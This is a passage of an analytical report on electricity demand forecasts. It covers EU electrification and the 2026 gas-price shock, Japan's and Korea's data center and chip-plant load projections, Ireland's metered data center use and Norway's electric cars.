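This mix is demanding but possible. Electric car sales would have to grow by 25% a year, which would make about 60% of new cars fully electric in 2030. Europeans buy roughly 1.5 million vans and 300,000 trucks a year, so more than a quarter of the vans and about a ninth of the trucks sold over the five years would have to be electric. About a tenth of new vans and a few percent of new trucks are electric now, so trucks are the least certain part of the total.

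Evidence since February has strengthened the case for the IEA's forecast. Electric car registrations grew about 30% in 2025, the latest figure the agency had when it made the forecast, and growth has since risen to 50%. Regulation may explain some of the increase. The EU tightened its carbon dioxide limits for new cars in 2025 but let manufacturers meet them on average over 2025 to 2027, so a company that fell short in 2025 has to sell more electric cars in 2026 and 2027. Growth could slow once that period ends.

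If sales instead stay at 2.8 million a year, and vans and trucks electrify slowly, transport would add about 50 TWh, half the forecast. The transport forecast is therefore optimistic, but total EU demand would still grow by about 240 TWh, or 1.9% a year.

### Heat pumps

If each heat pump uses 4,000 kWh a year, as in the US estimate, replacing a million boilers with heat pumps adds about 4 TWh to annual electricity demand. Europeans buy roughly 2 million heat pumps a year. Five years of sales would add 20 TWh if half of them replace gas or oil boilers, and 40 TWh if all of them do.

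The true figure is more likely to be at or below the lower end. Many of the units are small air-to-air models that people buy mainly for cooling. Others replace electric heaters, which are common in France. An electric heater needs 12,000 kWh to supply the same heat, so replacing it saves 8,000 kWh, which offsets the added demand from two houses that switch from gas. If a million of the homes that buy heat pumps previously had electric heaters, the 20 TWh falls to 12 TWh.

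Heat pump sales rose by an average of 9% across 13 European countries in the first half of 2025, according to the IEA, but remained below their 2022 record. Since January 2025, EU rules have barred public subsidies for new boilers that run only on fossil fuels, which should help sales. Heat pumps would still have to sell several times as fast to affect electricity demand as much as electric cars do.

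### Taxes, prices and weak industry

Heat pump sales are slow partly because most EU governments add more taxes and levies per kilowatt-hour to electricity than to gas. Many of them paid for early wind and solar farms through charges on electricity bills. The EU's carbon market also charges power plants for their emissions but does not yet cover household boilers.

Taxes can determine whether a heat pump or a gas boiler is cheaper. In a hypothetical house, the heat pump uses 4,000 kWh of electricity a year, while the boiler, which is 90% efficient, uses 13,300 kWh of gas.

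| | Electricity price (euro cents per kWh) | Gas price (euro cents per kWh) | Heat pump, yearly cost | Gas boiler, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tax | 24 | 8 | €960 | €1,070 |
| After tax | 33 | 9.5 | €1,320 | €1,270 |

The heat pump costs €110 a year less to run than the boiler before tax, but €50 more after tax. It is also more expensive to buy and install. For these two machines, the heat pump is cheaper to run as long as electricity costs less than about 3.3 times as much as gas.

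This obstacle hardly affects cars, which are the larger part of the forecast. At the same taxed price of 33 cents per kWh, an electric car costs about 6 cents per kilometer to run. A petrol car that burns 6 liters per 100 km costs about 10 cents per kilometer at €1.70 a liter, partly because governments tax motor fuel heavily too. Cutting electricity taxes would therefore do more for households with boilers than for total demand by 2030.

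For factories, the price of electricity is a bigger problem than the tax on it. Energy-intensive companies in the EU paid on average twice as much for electricity in 2024 as those in the United States and 50% more than those in China, according to the IEA. Chemical plants run 9.5% below their 2014 to 2019 level, according to the industry association, and their output fell again in 2025. Carmakers produced about 10% fewer vehicles in the EU in 2025 than in 2019. An index based on a monthly survey of purchasing managers in euro area factories stayed below 50, which indicates decline, for more than 40 months, except in August 2025.

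Some evidence does point to a recovery in industry. The same survey averaged about 5% higher in 2025 than in 2024. Steel and aluminum output held steady, and drug makers expanded strongly. The EU has also promised more than €100 billion for clean manufacturing. But the IEA assumes a moderate industrial recovery rather than deriving one from these signs, and after two flat or nearly flat years that assumption needs more support. If industrial use stays where it is, EU demand would grow by 1.9% a year instead of 2.3%. If transport also added only 50 TWh, growth would be about 1.5% a year.

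Electricity's share of final energy consumption is another reason for doubt. In the EU it has stayed just above 20% for about fifteen years, while China's has doubled since 2005 to more than 27%. If total energy use stayed the same, the IEA's forecast of 12% more electricity would raise the EU's share from 21% to about 23.5% in five years. The actual rise would be larger, since electric cars use less energy than the fuel-burning cars they replace.

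The stalled share is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks. The switch to electric cars had begun during those fifteen years but was too small to move the share, since eight million electric cars use less than 1% of the EU's electricity. Falling industrial use of electricity also held the share down in 2022 and 2023. The stall does show that Europe has little experience of electrifying anything quickly, and it still has little in heating and industry.

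### Germany, France and the rest of the EU

Germany has the widest gap between recent growth and the forecast. Its demand rose by about 0.5% in 2025, but the IEA expects it to grow by more than 2.5% a year to 2030 as more heating and transport become electric. The forecast also assumes that energy-intensive industry will recover.

Electric cars can account for only part of that growth. They reached 37% of the German market in October 2026, according to VDA's *Deutscher Pkw-Markt* (2026), a press release from the German carmakers' association. Germans buy roughly 3 million cars a year, so at that share they would add about 1.1 million electric ones, which use 2.4 to 3.5 TWh a year. Germany uses roughly 500 TWh a year, so growth of 2.5% means 12 or 13 TWh more every year. The new electric cars would account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of that increase.

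German car factories, meanwhile, built 3.37 million cars in the first ten months of 2026, 4% fewer than a year earlier and 15% fewer than in the same months of 2019. Foreign orders were down 16% in October. Germany is switching to electric vehicles faster than the IEA could have known in February, but one of its main industries shows no sign of the recovery that the forecast assumes.

In France, electricity demand fell by an average of 1.6% a year between 2018 and 2023, then grew by just under 1% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. The IEA expects growth to average 2.0% a year to 2030, with the pace increasing toward the end of the period. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, gives a range of 0.9% to 2.5% a year in its December 2025 outlook, which adds up to growth of about 5% to 13% over five years. If demand across the EU grew at RTE's lowest rate, it would not regain its 2021 level until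 about 2029.

Other countries show that faster growth is possible, as the IEA's figures in the table indicate.

| | Growth in 2025 | Forecast yearly growth, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | about 0.5% | over 2.5% |
| France | about 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Italy | almost none | about 2% |
| Spain | just over 3% | just under 2% |
| Poland | over 3% | 2.1% |
| Denmark | about 4% | 3.6% |
| European Union | 0.9% | 2.3% |

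Spain's growth came from new industrial activity, electric heating and transport, and tourism. Data centers and electrification are raising Danish demand. But the IEA expects growth in Spain, Poland and Denmark to slow, so the acceleration in total EU demand has to come largely from Germany, France and Italy, the biggest economies, where demand has been weakest. Italian demand fell by 0.4% a year between 2018 and 2024. A forecast that relied on continued growth in countries where demand is already rising would be safer, but the total would be smaller.

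### Demand in 2026 and the gas-price shock

So far, demand growth looks stronger in 2026 than in 2025. In July, the IEA forecast growth of 2% for the year, or about 50 TWh, up from the 1.5% it had forecast a year earlier. It cites electrification, a cold first quarter and summer heatwaves, so some of the growth will again be due to weather. In March, European demand was still below its level before the 2022 crisis, according to S&P Global's *European power supply in better shape than 2022, but still lacks flexibility* (2026).

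Growth is uneven across the EU. In Romania, final electricity consumption fell by 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, to 35.7 TWh, according to ACTMedia's *Electricity consumption falls by 4.1% in first nine months of 2026* (2026). That drop of 1.5 TWh is too small to change the EU total much. Rooftop solar may explain part of it, because almost 395,000 Romanian customers now generate some of their own power.

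This growth has continued through a new energy shock. The war between the United States and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas supply. European gas prices rose to their highest level since the 2022–2023 crisis.

Gas affects the price of all electricity because wholesale markets pay every power plant the price of the most expensive one needed at the time. A typical gas plant burns about 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity. If gas rises from €30 to €45 per MWh, the plant's fuel cost rises from €60 to €90 per MWh of electricity. On a windless winter evening, when gas plants are needed, every other plant receives the higher price too. On a sunny afternoon in May, solar and wind may cover demand without any gas, so the gas price has little effect.

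The shock therefore reached electricity prices slowly. Gas prices rose by 60% between February and March, but the EU's average day-ahead electricity price fell by 9%, according to the industry association Eurelectric, cited in Review Energy's *Renewable generation limits the impact of higher gas prices in Europe*. Fraunhofer ISE's *Solar Power on the Rise Across Europe* reports that German power prices were largely independent of gas during the spring. The EU's wholesale price averaged about $105 per megawatt-hour in the first half of the year, 15% more than a year earlier, according to IWR Online's *IEA Mid-Year Analysis 2026* (2026). In Spain and Portugal, more solar and wind power brought prices down, according to AleaSoft's *Gas and demand drive up European electricity market prices* (2026).

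Most customers did not face even that increase at first, because retail contracts adjust months after the wholesale market. Euronews' *Electricity and gas prices in Europe* (2026) reports that households paid less for electricity and gas in the first half of 2026. Eurostat's *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026) reports that prices for businesses also fell. Steady demand in the first half of the year is therefore poor evidence that customers can tolerate the shock.

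By autumn, solar power was doing less to hold down prices. The average spot price in Europe reached €175 per megawatt-hour in October, 70% more than in July, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *European electricity prices surge as winter begins* (2026). Since July, the price of contracts for delivery in 2027 has risen by 23% in Poland, 65% in Germany and 107% in France. Companies that buy next year's electricity now will pay these prices, so the effect on industrial demand is more likely to appear in 2027 than in 2026. The IEA made its latest forecast before this surge.

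If industrial electricity use fell by 6% again, as it did in the last crisis, demand would drop by about 50 TWh, as much as the IEA expects industry to add by 2030. A fall that large is not the most likely outcome. Europe has twice as much solar capacity as in 2022, and French nuclear plants, many of which were out of service then, are running well. The factories most sensitive to power prices may also have closed or cut back already. Expensive oil gives drivers another reason to buy electric cars, although expensive electricity gives households less reason to buy heat pumps.

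In September, the European Commission was seeking the authority to order cuts in electricity demand during future energy crises, according to plans described in Euronews' *Brussels seeks power to order electricity demand cuts in energy crisis* (2026).

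## Japan and Korea

Japan's electricity demand fell 5.6% between fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2025, from 851 TWh to 803 TWh, according to *全国及び供給区域ごとの需要想定（2026 年度）* (2026), the latest ten-year forecast from Japan's grid coordinator, the Organization for Cross-regional Coordination of Transmission Operators (OCCTO). (The Japanese fiscal year starts in April.) Households, commercial customers and industry each cut their use by the same 5.6%. This even decline suggests broad causes, such as more efficient equipment and a shrinking population, more than the loss of one industry. Rooftop solar also lowered households' purchases from the grid.

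The IEA estimates that Japan's electricity demand rose by about 1.6% in 2025, or roughly 13 TWh, and calls this "a sharp reversal of the declining trend". It attributes the rise to the weather, data centers and electrification. The estimate uses data for the first 11 months of the year from OCCTO, Japan's grid coordinator. But OCCTO's weather-corrected figures for fiscal 2025 show that use by customers fell by 0.2%, while the total including grid losses rose by 0.2%.

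The two periods differ by three months, but weather is probably the main reason for the gap. For Hokkaido, the northern island, OCCTO's *供給区域需要想定（年度）* (2026) gives demand with and without a weather correction, and the uncorrected figure is 1.9% higher. A similar difference across Japan could account for the whole 1.6%, depending on how unusual the weather was in 2024. The rise in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the decline has ended, and the case for a reversal depends on what companies build next.

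### What drives the Japanese forecast

The IEA expects electricity demand to grow by around 1% in 2026, with growth rising to 1.5% in 2030 and averaging about 1.2% a year. It forecasts that household use will fall by 0.6% a year while commercial and industrial use grows by 1.8%. These two rates produce the 1.2% average if households use about a quarter of the electricity.

OCCTO also expects household use to fall by 0.6% a year. The IEA attributes the decline to efficiency, but population explains most of it in OCCTO's forecast. OCCTO assumes that Japan's population will fall from 123 million in 2025 to 117 million in 2035. Household use per person would therefore stay close to 2,400 kWh a year, which means that efficiency gains do little more than offset new uses. (OCCTO's household category also includes small shops, workshops and street lights, so the true figure per person is lower.)

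OCCTO expects commercial use to stay nearly flat because efficiency gains roughly offset economic growth. It expects industrial use to grow by 1.7% a year, almost entirely because of new data centers and semiconductor plants. Unlike the IEA and the EIA, OCCTO counts most new data centers as industrial customers, so Japan's sector totals alone could make data center growth look like manufacturing growth.

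OCCTO avoids that confusion by publishing separate figures for the new sites. It expects new and expanded data centers to use 4.8 TWh in fiscal 2026, 24.3 TWh in 2030 and 49.4 TWh in 2035. It expects new semiconductor plants to use 1.8, 6.5 and 7.4 TWh in the same years. The table shows how much each group adds to demand after fiscal 2026.

| Use | Change, 2026–2030 (TWh) | Share of growth | Change, 2026–2035 (TWh) | Share of growth |
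|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centers | +19.5 | 93% | +44.6 | 104% |
| New semiconductor plants | +4.7 | 22% | +5.6 | 13% |
| Other commercial and industrial use | +3.5 | 17% | +7.5 | 18% |
| Households and other small customers | −6.8 | −33% | −15.0 | −35% |
| Total | +20.9 | 100% | +42.7 | 100% |

Data centers account for 104% of the net growth in demand because the fall in household use outweighs the growth at chip plants and everywhere else. The total increase is still small, and demand in fiscal 2035 would be 846 TWh, below its 2014 level.

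FoE Japan (2026), an environmental group, argues on similar grounds that fears of a surge are exaggerated. It estimates that data centers use about 0.4% of Japan's electricity and calculates that efficiency gains elsewhere could offset their growth. One of its two calculations of the 0.4% share is wrong because it divides OCCTO's 0.64 GW for 2026, which covers only new and expanded sites, by the national peak. The group is right that data centers will remain a small part of total demand through 2030, but they can still account for nearly all of the growth because little else is growing.

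The growth is also uneven across the country. The Tokyo area accounts for 29 of the 43 TWh added by fiscal 2035. Demand grows fastest, at 1.2% a year, in Hokkaido, where the state-backed chipmaker Rapidus has its plant (The Japan Times, 2025). On the island of Shikoku, demand shrinks by 1.0% a year.

### How OCCTO counts projects that may not be built

OCCTO's forecast starts from statistical relationships between past demand and measures such as population, economic output and industrial production. These relationships can't predict demand from a kind of customer that barely existed in the past, so since the fiscal 2024 plan, regional grid companies have added the demand from each large data center and chip plant to the forecast individually.

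A project has to count once its developer has reached the stage of signing, and being billed under, a contract to pay for its share of the grid construction. Before that stage, the grid company decides whether the project is likely to go ahead, using evidence such as detailed engineering studies, subsidy awards and company announcements. It then scales down the developer's request:

peak demand = contracted power × correction

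annual electricity = peak demand × load factor × hours of operation

The correction reflects how much of their contracted power similar sites have used. The load factor is average power as a share of peak power, and OCCTO's totals imply about 85% for data centers. If a developer asks for 100 megawatts and similar sites have peaked at 60% of their contracts, the grid company would enter 60 megawatts and, at that load factor, about 0.45 TWh a year. That is about half of what the site would use running at 100 megawatts all year.

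This rule keeps out most of the speculative requests that inflate American forecasts, but it can't prevent delays. OCCTO (2025) forecast demand of 852 TWh in fiscal 2034. OCCTO's new forecast for that year is 842 TWh, mainly because data center developers postponed construction or changed their designs. Shulman Advisory's *Data Center Market Update 2* (2026) notes that the new forecast for data centers' peak demand is lower than the earlier one until around fiscal 2033 and higher after that.

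The rule may also make the forecast for chip plants too low in later years. Their projected electricity use hardly rises after fiscal 2031, probably because few chipmakers commit to a grid connection that far ahead.

Some companies expect much more growth than OCCTO does. Kyushu Electric Power (2025) believes demand in its region, a center of chipmaking, could rise by 20% to 30% by fiscal 2034, compared with about 3% in OCCTO's forecast at the time. That would add roughly 17 to 26 TWh in one region, about as much as OCCTO expects all of Japan to add by 2030. The company hopes to profit from this growth, so its estimate should be treated with caution. Eight utilities plan about 15 GW of new substation capacity, more than twice the 6.6 GW that OCCTO forecasts for data centers in 2035, according to Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 27* (2026). But substations need spare capacity and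 have to be near their customers, so demand may be lower than the planned capacity.

OCCTO has, however, overestimated demand in the past. In January 2022 it expected demand to recover to 837 TWh in fiscal 2023 and then decline, according to Argus Media's *Japan’s Power Demand Forecast to Fall Towards 2031-32* (2022). Actual demand in fiscal 2023 was 804 TWh, 4% lower than forecast.

The IEA's forecast is also well above OCCTO's, which works out at 0.5% a year to 2030. The IEA's rate of 1.2% a year would add about 49 TWh to OCCTO's fiscal 2025 total by 2030, 28 TWh more than OCCTO expects. OCCTO warns that its method may miss a policy-driven rise in electrification, which could explain part of the difference. But it would take 13 million electric cars, each using 2,160 kWh a year, to fill the whole gap. Japanese buyers register roughly 4.5 million new cars a year, and only a few percent are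 fully electric. Unless many more data centers open than OCCTO's forecast includes, growth closer to 0.5% looks more likely.

OCCTO forecast almost no increase for fiscal 2026 (0.03 TWh). The gas-price shock has since pushed Japan's second-quarter wholesale power prices more than 30% above their level a year earlier, according to the IEA, which gives companies another reason to save electricity. Grid connections have become the more pressing problem for data centers. In March, OCCTO's *第１号議案 補足資料（２０２６年度供給計画の取りまとめについて）* (2026) repeated a concern that customers might reserve grid capacity before deciding how much they need. By October, an industry ministry working group had begun discussing how to connect data centers and chip plants faster, according to Shulman Advisory (2026).

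### Korea's record peak in a flat year

Korea's electricity demand was roughly flat in 2025, according to the IEA, yet the load on its grid reached a record 104 GW in August. A brief peak adds little to annual demand, because an hour at 104 GW uses about 0.1 TWh and Korea generates roughly 600 TWh a year.

Air conditioning during record heat waves caused the 2025 peak. A heat wave that adds 5 GW for six hours a day on 20 days would raise the peak by about 5%, but annual demand by only 0.6 TWh, or 0.1%. Daily peaks in July averaged 5.6% higher than a year earlier. Even if demand had been that much higher in every hour of the month, the annual total would have risen by only about 0.5%. A small drop in other months, or at factories, was enough to cancel that increase.

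Peak and annual demand have also diverged in Japan, over a longer period. The peak rose by 1.2% between fiscal 2014 and 2025 while annual demand fell, so the national load factor dropped from 65.1% to 60.6%. Data centers raise the load factor because they run day and night. Largely for that reason, OCCTO forecasts that it will recover to 61.4% by 2035.

Grid planners have to build for the peak, so Korea's official forecasts are mostly in gigawatts. Converting them to annual demand requires a load factor, and the choice makes a large difference. The 11th Basic Plan, the national electricity plan completed in February 2025, projects that data centers will draw 6.2 GW at their peak and use 30 TWh in 2038, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh*. These figures imply a load factor of 55%. At OCCTO's load factor of 85%, the same 6.2 GW would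 use 46 TWh.

### How large Korea expects each source of growth to be

The IEA expects Korean demand to grow by 1.3% a year from 2026 to 2030, driven by semiconductor clusters, AI data centers and electrification. It doesn't give a figure for each driver, but the government does in the 15-year Basic Plans it publishes every two years. The 11th plan put peak demand at 129.3 GW in 2038, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Finalizes 11th Basic Electricity Plan*. In April 2026, a first forecast for the 12th plan put peak demand at 131.8 GW and annual demand at 657.6 TWh in 2040, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Peak Power Demand Projected to Reach 131.8 GW by 2040*.

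The government then announced three "megaprojects" in chips and AI. By August, the planning committee had raised its forecast of maximum power demand in 2040 to 158.4 GW, or 165 GW in its high scenario, as The Asia Business Daily's *"Impact of Mega Projects" Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%* (2026) reports. The table uses the lower scenario.

| Contribution to peak demand (GW) | 11th plan, for 2038 | April 2026, for 2040 | August 2026, for 2040 |
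|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other advanced industry | 1.4 (Yongin cluster only) | 4.0 | 24.6 |
| Data centers | 4.4 | 4.0 | 11.9 |
| Electrification | 11.0 (vehicles and steelmaking) | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| All other demand (remainder) | 112.5 | 106.6 | 104.9 |
| Total | 129.3 | 131.8 | 158.4 |

Other figures for the 11th plan differ from these. Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea unveils nuclear development plan* gives 15.4 GW for the chip industry. That number came from a survey of chipmakers' plans, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Carbon-Free Bidding, SMR, LNG Cogeneration*. The 1.4 GW is probably only what planners added to the industrial growth already in their model. The 4.4 GW and 6.2 GW for data centers probably differ for the same reason.

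In the August forecast, advanced industry accounts for 45% of the growth in demand, electrification for 31% and data centers for 22%. All other demand is about equal to the present record of 104 GW. Electrification's share was 62% in the April forecast. It halved because the committee added so many chip factories, while electrification's contribution in gigawatts hardly changed.

According to *메가프로젝트 전력수요 38GW 더 는다…김성환 “전력은 국가 안보자산”* (이, 2026), the megaprojects would draw about 38 GW and use 260 TWh a year, more than 40% of the electricity Korea generated in 2025. The IEA made its forecast before the announcement, and most of the new demand would come after 2030. If peak demand grows by 1.3% a year until 2030, it will reach 111 GW. It would then have to grow by 3.6% a year for a decade to reach 158.4 GW.

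### Doubts about the Korean forecast

The climate and energy ministry is considering removing 3 to 4 GW from the August figure of 11.9 GW, according to 서울신문's *“AIDC 전력 수요 생각보다 안 커”… 3~4GW 제외될 듯* (2026). That would leave 8 to 9 GW, still twice the April figure. On October 26, the minister, Kim Sung-whan, told parliament that companies' estimates for AI data centers had been very optimistic and that fewer of the plans were firm than expected, according to 송 (2026), in *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'*. Kim expects to submit the final plan in late December or early January.

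Connection requests are as unreliable in Korea as in Texas. By August 2023, developers of 117 data centers had applied to the national utility, KEPCO, for 7.3 GW by 2027, and KEPCO estimated that it could supply 76 of them. Applications have since reached 732 sites and 49.4 GW by 2029, according to 김 (2026), in *AIDC·반도체 산단에 ‘전력 허수 경보’…정밀 수요예측 체계 시급[대한민국 전기국가 2035⑤]*. The article also cites an audit that found 67.7% of power-use notices were speculative. If the same proportion of the requested capacity is speculative, about 16 GW of the 49.4 GW is real.

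The forecast for chip factories deserves more doubt than it has received, because it rose by 20.6 GW between April and August, compared with 7.9 GW for data centers. Chipmakers have contracted for about 40 GW, of which the committee treated 36.8 GW as highly feasible. The forecast peaks at 24.6 GW, two-thirds of the highly feasible amount. The usual gap between contracted and actual load could easily account for that reduction, leaving hardly any allowance for factories that companies delay or cancel. OCCTO, by comparison, counts 1 GW of new chip plants in all of Japan by 2035.

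Outsiders can't easily check the Korean numbers. Climate Media Hub, a Korean group, says that the ministry promised more transparency but did not publish its model or data in April, and that the megaproject figures depend on information from companies, according to 정 (2026), in *이재명정부의 전기본…'졸속'에 '속도전' '일방적 자료' [지금은 기후위기]*. An energy company director quoted in the same article wants to know what the planners assumed about the efficiency of AI chips and servers.

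The 2025 record appears to have stood through most of summer 2026. In late August, The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch* (2026) still put the all-time peak at about 104 GW.

### Factories that make chips for AI

The IEA lists chip and battery factories as large industrial loads, separate from data centers. Electricity demand from new chip plants therefore counts as industrial growth, although AI is part of the reason companies are building so many. Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and they would need fewer factories without AI servers.

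One could therefore count these factories as part of AI's electricity use. But it is hard to decide how much of each factory to include, because a plant may make memory for phones and cars as well as for AI servers, and companies don't generally publish electricity use by product. AI companies also buy transformers, turbines and steel, which also take electricity to make, so it is hard to know where to stop counting. National shares would become harder to interpret too, because a chip made in Korea may be used in Virginia.

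OCCTO counts chip plants as industry but reports them separately, so the effect of this classification can be tested. The effect is small in Japan, where new data centers account for 104% of demand growth from fiscal 2026 to 2035 and adding every new chip plant raises the figure to 118%. It is much larger in Korea, where data centers account for 22% of the growth in peak demand to 2040 in the August forecast. Attributing half of the load from advanced industry to AI raises the share to 45%, and attributing all of it raises the share to 67%.

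A fall in AI investment would reduce orders for chips as well as for data centers, so it makes sense to consider their risks together. The effects would differ, because an empty data center uses little electricity, whereas a finished chip plant can switch to making memory for other products and keep running. The factories that companies have not yet started building are most at risk, and they make up much of Korea's forecast.

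## Ireland, Norway, Canada and Australia

In a large economy, data centers, electric cars, weather and rooftop solar all change electricity demand at once, and separating their effects takes a lot of estimation. The effects are easier to separate in four smaller countries, each with one influence that is unusually strong or well measured. Ireland has metered figures for data centers, almost all new cars sold in Norway are electric, Canada had a much colder winter in 2025 than in 2024, and more than a third of Australian households have solar panels.

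### Metered data centers in Ireland

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) adds up the meter readings of the country's data centers. No US agency has yet done this for US data centers. The source data don't label data centers, so the CSO finds them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and checking what the heaviest electricity users do. It could miss a small data center in an office building, but because it uses meter readings, it doesn't have to guess how hard the servers run.

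| Year | Data centers (TWh) | All other customers (TWh) | Total (TWh) | Data centers' share of total | Increase at data centers (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.24 | 23.36 | 24.60 | 5% | |
| 2016 | 1.48 | 23.87 | 25.36 | 6% | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 1.76 | 23.96 | 25.73 | 7% | 0.28 |
| 2018 | 2.18 | 24.55 | 26.73 | 8% | 0.42 |
| 2019 | 2.49 | 24.02 | 26.51 | 9% | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 3.03 | 24.03 | 27.06 | 11% | 0.54 |
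| 2021 | 4.01 | 24.49 | 28.51 | 14% | 0.98 |
| 2022 | 5.27 | 24.55 | 29.82 | 18% | 1.26 |
| 2023 | 6.34 | 24.24 | 30.58 | 21% | 1.07 |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 24.93 | 31.90 | 22% | 0.63 |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 25.32 | 32.99 | 23% | 0.69 |

Ireland's data centers used six times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2015. The country's total consumption grew by 3.0% a year over the decade, but consumption outside data centers grew by only 0.8% a year. Because the population rose by roughly 15%, electricity use per person outside data centers fell. Without data centers, Ireland's electricity demand would have followed much the same trend as the rest of Europe's.

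Their share of the growth depends heavily on the years chosen.

| Period | Data centers (TWh) | All other customers (TWh) | Total (TWh) | Data centers' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | +2.77 | +1.13 | +3.91 | 71% |
| 2021–2023 | +2.33 | −0.25 | +2.08 | 112% |
| 2023–2025 | +1.32 | +1.08 | +2.41 | 55% |
| 2015–2025 | +6.42 | +1.96 | +8.39 | 77% |

*Review of Large Energy User Connection Policy*, by the energy regulator CRU, gives a figure of 85% for 2015 to 2023, which agrees with the metered data. That figure is too high for the whole decade because other customers' electricity use began rising again in 2024.

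Weather can't explain much of this growth. Each 1°C drop in temperature adds about 40 megawatts to Irish demand, according to the *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035* from EirGrid and SONI, the grid operators of Ireland and Northern Ireland. If the colder half of the year were 1°C colder than in the previous year, demand would rise by about 0.18 TWh, a quarter of what data centers added in 2025.

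### Why the Dublin limits did not stop the growth

In November 2021, Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities told grid operators to consider whether a new data center could bring its own generation or storage. EirGrid then confirmed that it would not connect new data centers in Dublin for the foreseeable future, although projects already in the pipeline would go ahead, according to the national broadcaster RTÉ. EirGrid had issued seven alerts about tight supply within a year. Data centers' electricity use has risen by 91% since 2021.

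The growth continued because the limits applied to new contracts, and companies already held contracts for far more power than they were using. EirGrid and SONI count about 2,400 megavolt-amperes (MVA, close to megawatts here) of contracted capacity for data centers and similar technology sites, of which customers used 959 MVA in 2024. Nearly all the unused capacity is around Dublin and predates the 2021 rules. By June 2025, only one new data center had won a contract under those rules.

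Annual growth in data centers' electricity use fell by half between 2022 and 2024. Limits on new contracts are unlikely to be the main cause, because companies had a lot of unused capacity under existing contracts, and the limits should affect consumption only after companies have filled the sites they were already allowed to build. This reasoning may not hold if the unused contracts belonged mostly to companies that no longer needed them.

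The regulator replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. Under the new policy, a data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its maximum demand from the grid, according to the CRU. It must also cover at least 80% of its annual use with additional renewable projects in Ireland, and has six years to get them running. For example, a data center with a 100-megawatt connection and an average load of 60 megawatts would use 526 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. It would need 100 megawatts of generation or storage and 420 GWh a year of new renewable electricity. Supplying that much would take a 160-megawatt wind farm, assuming it produces 30% of its maximum output on average.

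Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* describes the policy as lifting a de facto ban around Dublin. The rules have changed, but EirGrid still considers Greater Dublin fully constrained for large data centers, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Data Centre Connection Rules*. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) adds that applications the operators were already processing stay under the 2021 rules. The new policy is therefore unlikely to affect consumption much before 2030.

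Growth over the next several years depends on the old contracts. EirGrid and SONI expect data centers and similar sites to draw 1,870 MVA in 2035, an average increase of about 83 MVA a year. The metered increase in 2025 was equivalent to 79 megawatts, so demand would have to grow only slightly faster than it does now to meet the forecast, although the operators expect faster growth before 2031 and slower growth after. They expect these sites to account for 32% of demand in 2030. A parliamentary committee heard projections of about 35% by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

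The operators expect total Irish demand to rise by 40% between 2024 and 2035. If data centers use the additional 911 MVA around the clock, they would account for about 8 TWh, or a little over half of the increase. Heat pumps would grow from 2% of demand to 7%, accounting for about another fifth of the increase. Data centers would therefore remain the largest source of growth, but with a smaller share than before 2023.

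The CRU cites an EirGrid projection of 9.4 TWh for 2025, rising to 14.6 TWh in 2034, but metered data center consumption in 2025 was 7.66 TWh. EirGrid's category covers data centers and other large technology sites with dedicated high-voltage connections, according to its *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland*. The other technology sites probably explain much of the gap, and the projection may also have been too high. Growth to 14.6 TWh is 55% from the projected 2025 figure and 91% from the metered one.

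Irish government-backed policy aims to make room for up to 5.8 GW of additional data centers by 2040, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026). These data centers would use 51 TWh a year at full power, well above Ireland's total consumption today. At half power they would use 25 TWh, about as much as all customers other than data centers use now. The energy researcher Hannah Daly and her co-authors point out that the 5.8 GW came from consulting stakeholders and is not a definitive forecast. The connection queues in Texas and Korea are not definitive forecasts either.

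### How much electricity Norway's cars use

Battery-electric cars made up 95.9% of new cars in Norway in 2025, up from 88.9% in 2024, and they now outnumber diesel cars on the road, according to electrive's *Battery-electric cars dominate Norway* (2026). At the end of 2025, 32.5% of all passenger cars were fully electric, according to MojaNorwegia's *Electric boom in Norway*. Norway is further along in the switch to electric cars than any other country. Most Norwegian homes also had electric heating long before electric cars arrived, so Norway has little of the switching from gas boilers that complicates the figures elsewhere in Europe.

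Electric vehicles add little to Norway's electricity demand. Battery-electric cars used 1.6 TWh in 2024, or 1.2% of national consumption of 138 TWh, according to Venter, who interviewed an adviser at the Norwegian Electric Vehicle Association for *Norway says new-car sales have reached 94% electric* (2025). *Norway's Electrification Drive*, an article from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, puts electricity use for all road transport at 2.8 TWh, or 2.0% of the national total. Vans, buses, trucks and plug-in hybrids probably account for most of the difference.

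The lower figure fits the estimate of 2,160 kWh per car used for the European Union. On average, somewhat over 700,000 of Norway's roughly 2.9 million cars were electric during 2024, and dividing the lower figure by that number gives about 2,200 kWh per car. This supports the figure only mildly, because the association may have calculated its total in a similar way.

Electric cars accounted for 29% of all kilometers driven in 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC, but electricity supplied only about 8% of the energy used in road transport. An electric car needs much less energy than a petrol or diesel one, and most heavy trucks still burn diesel.

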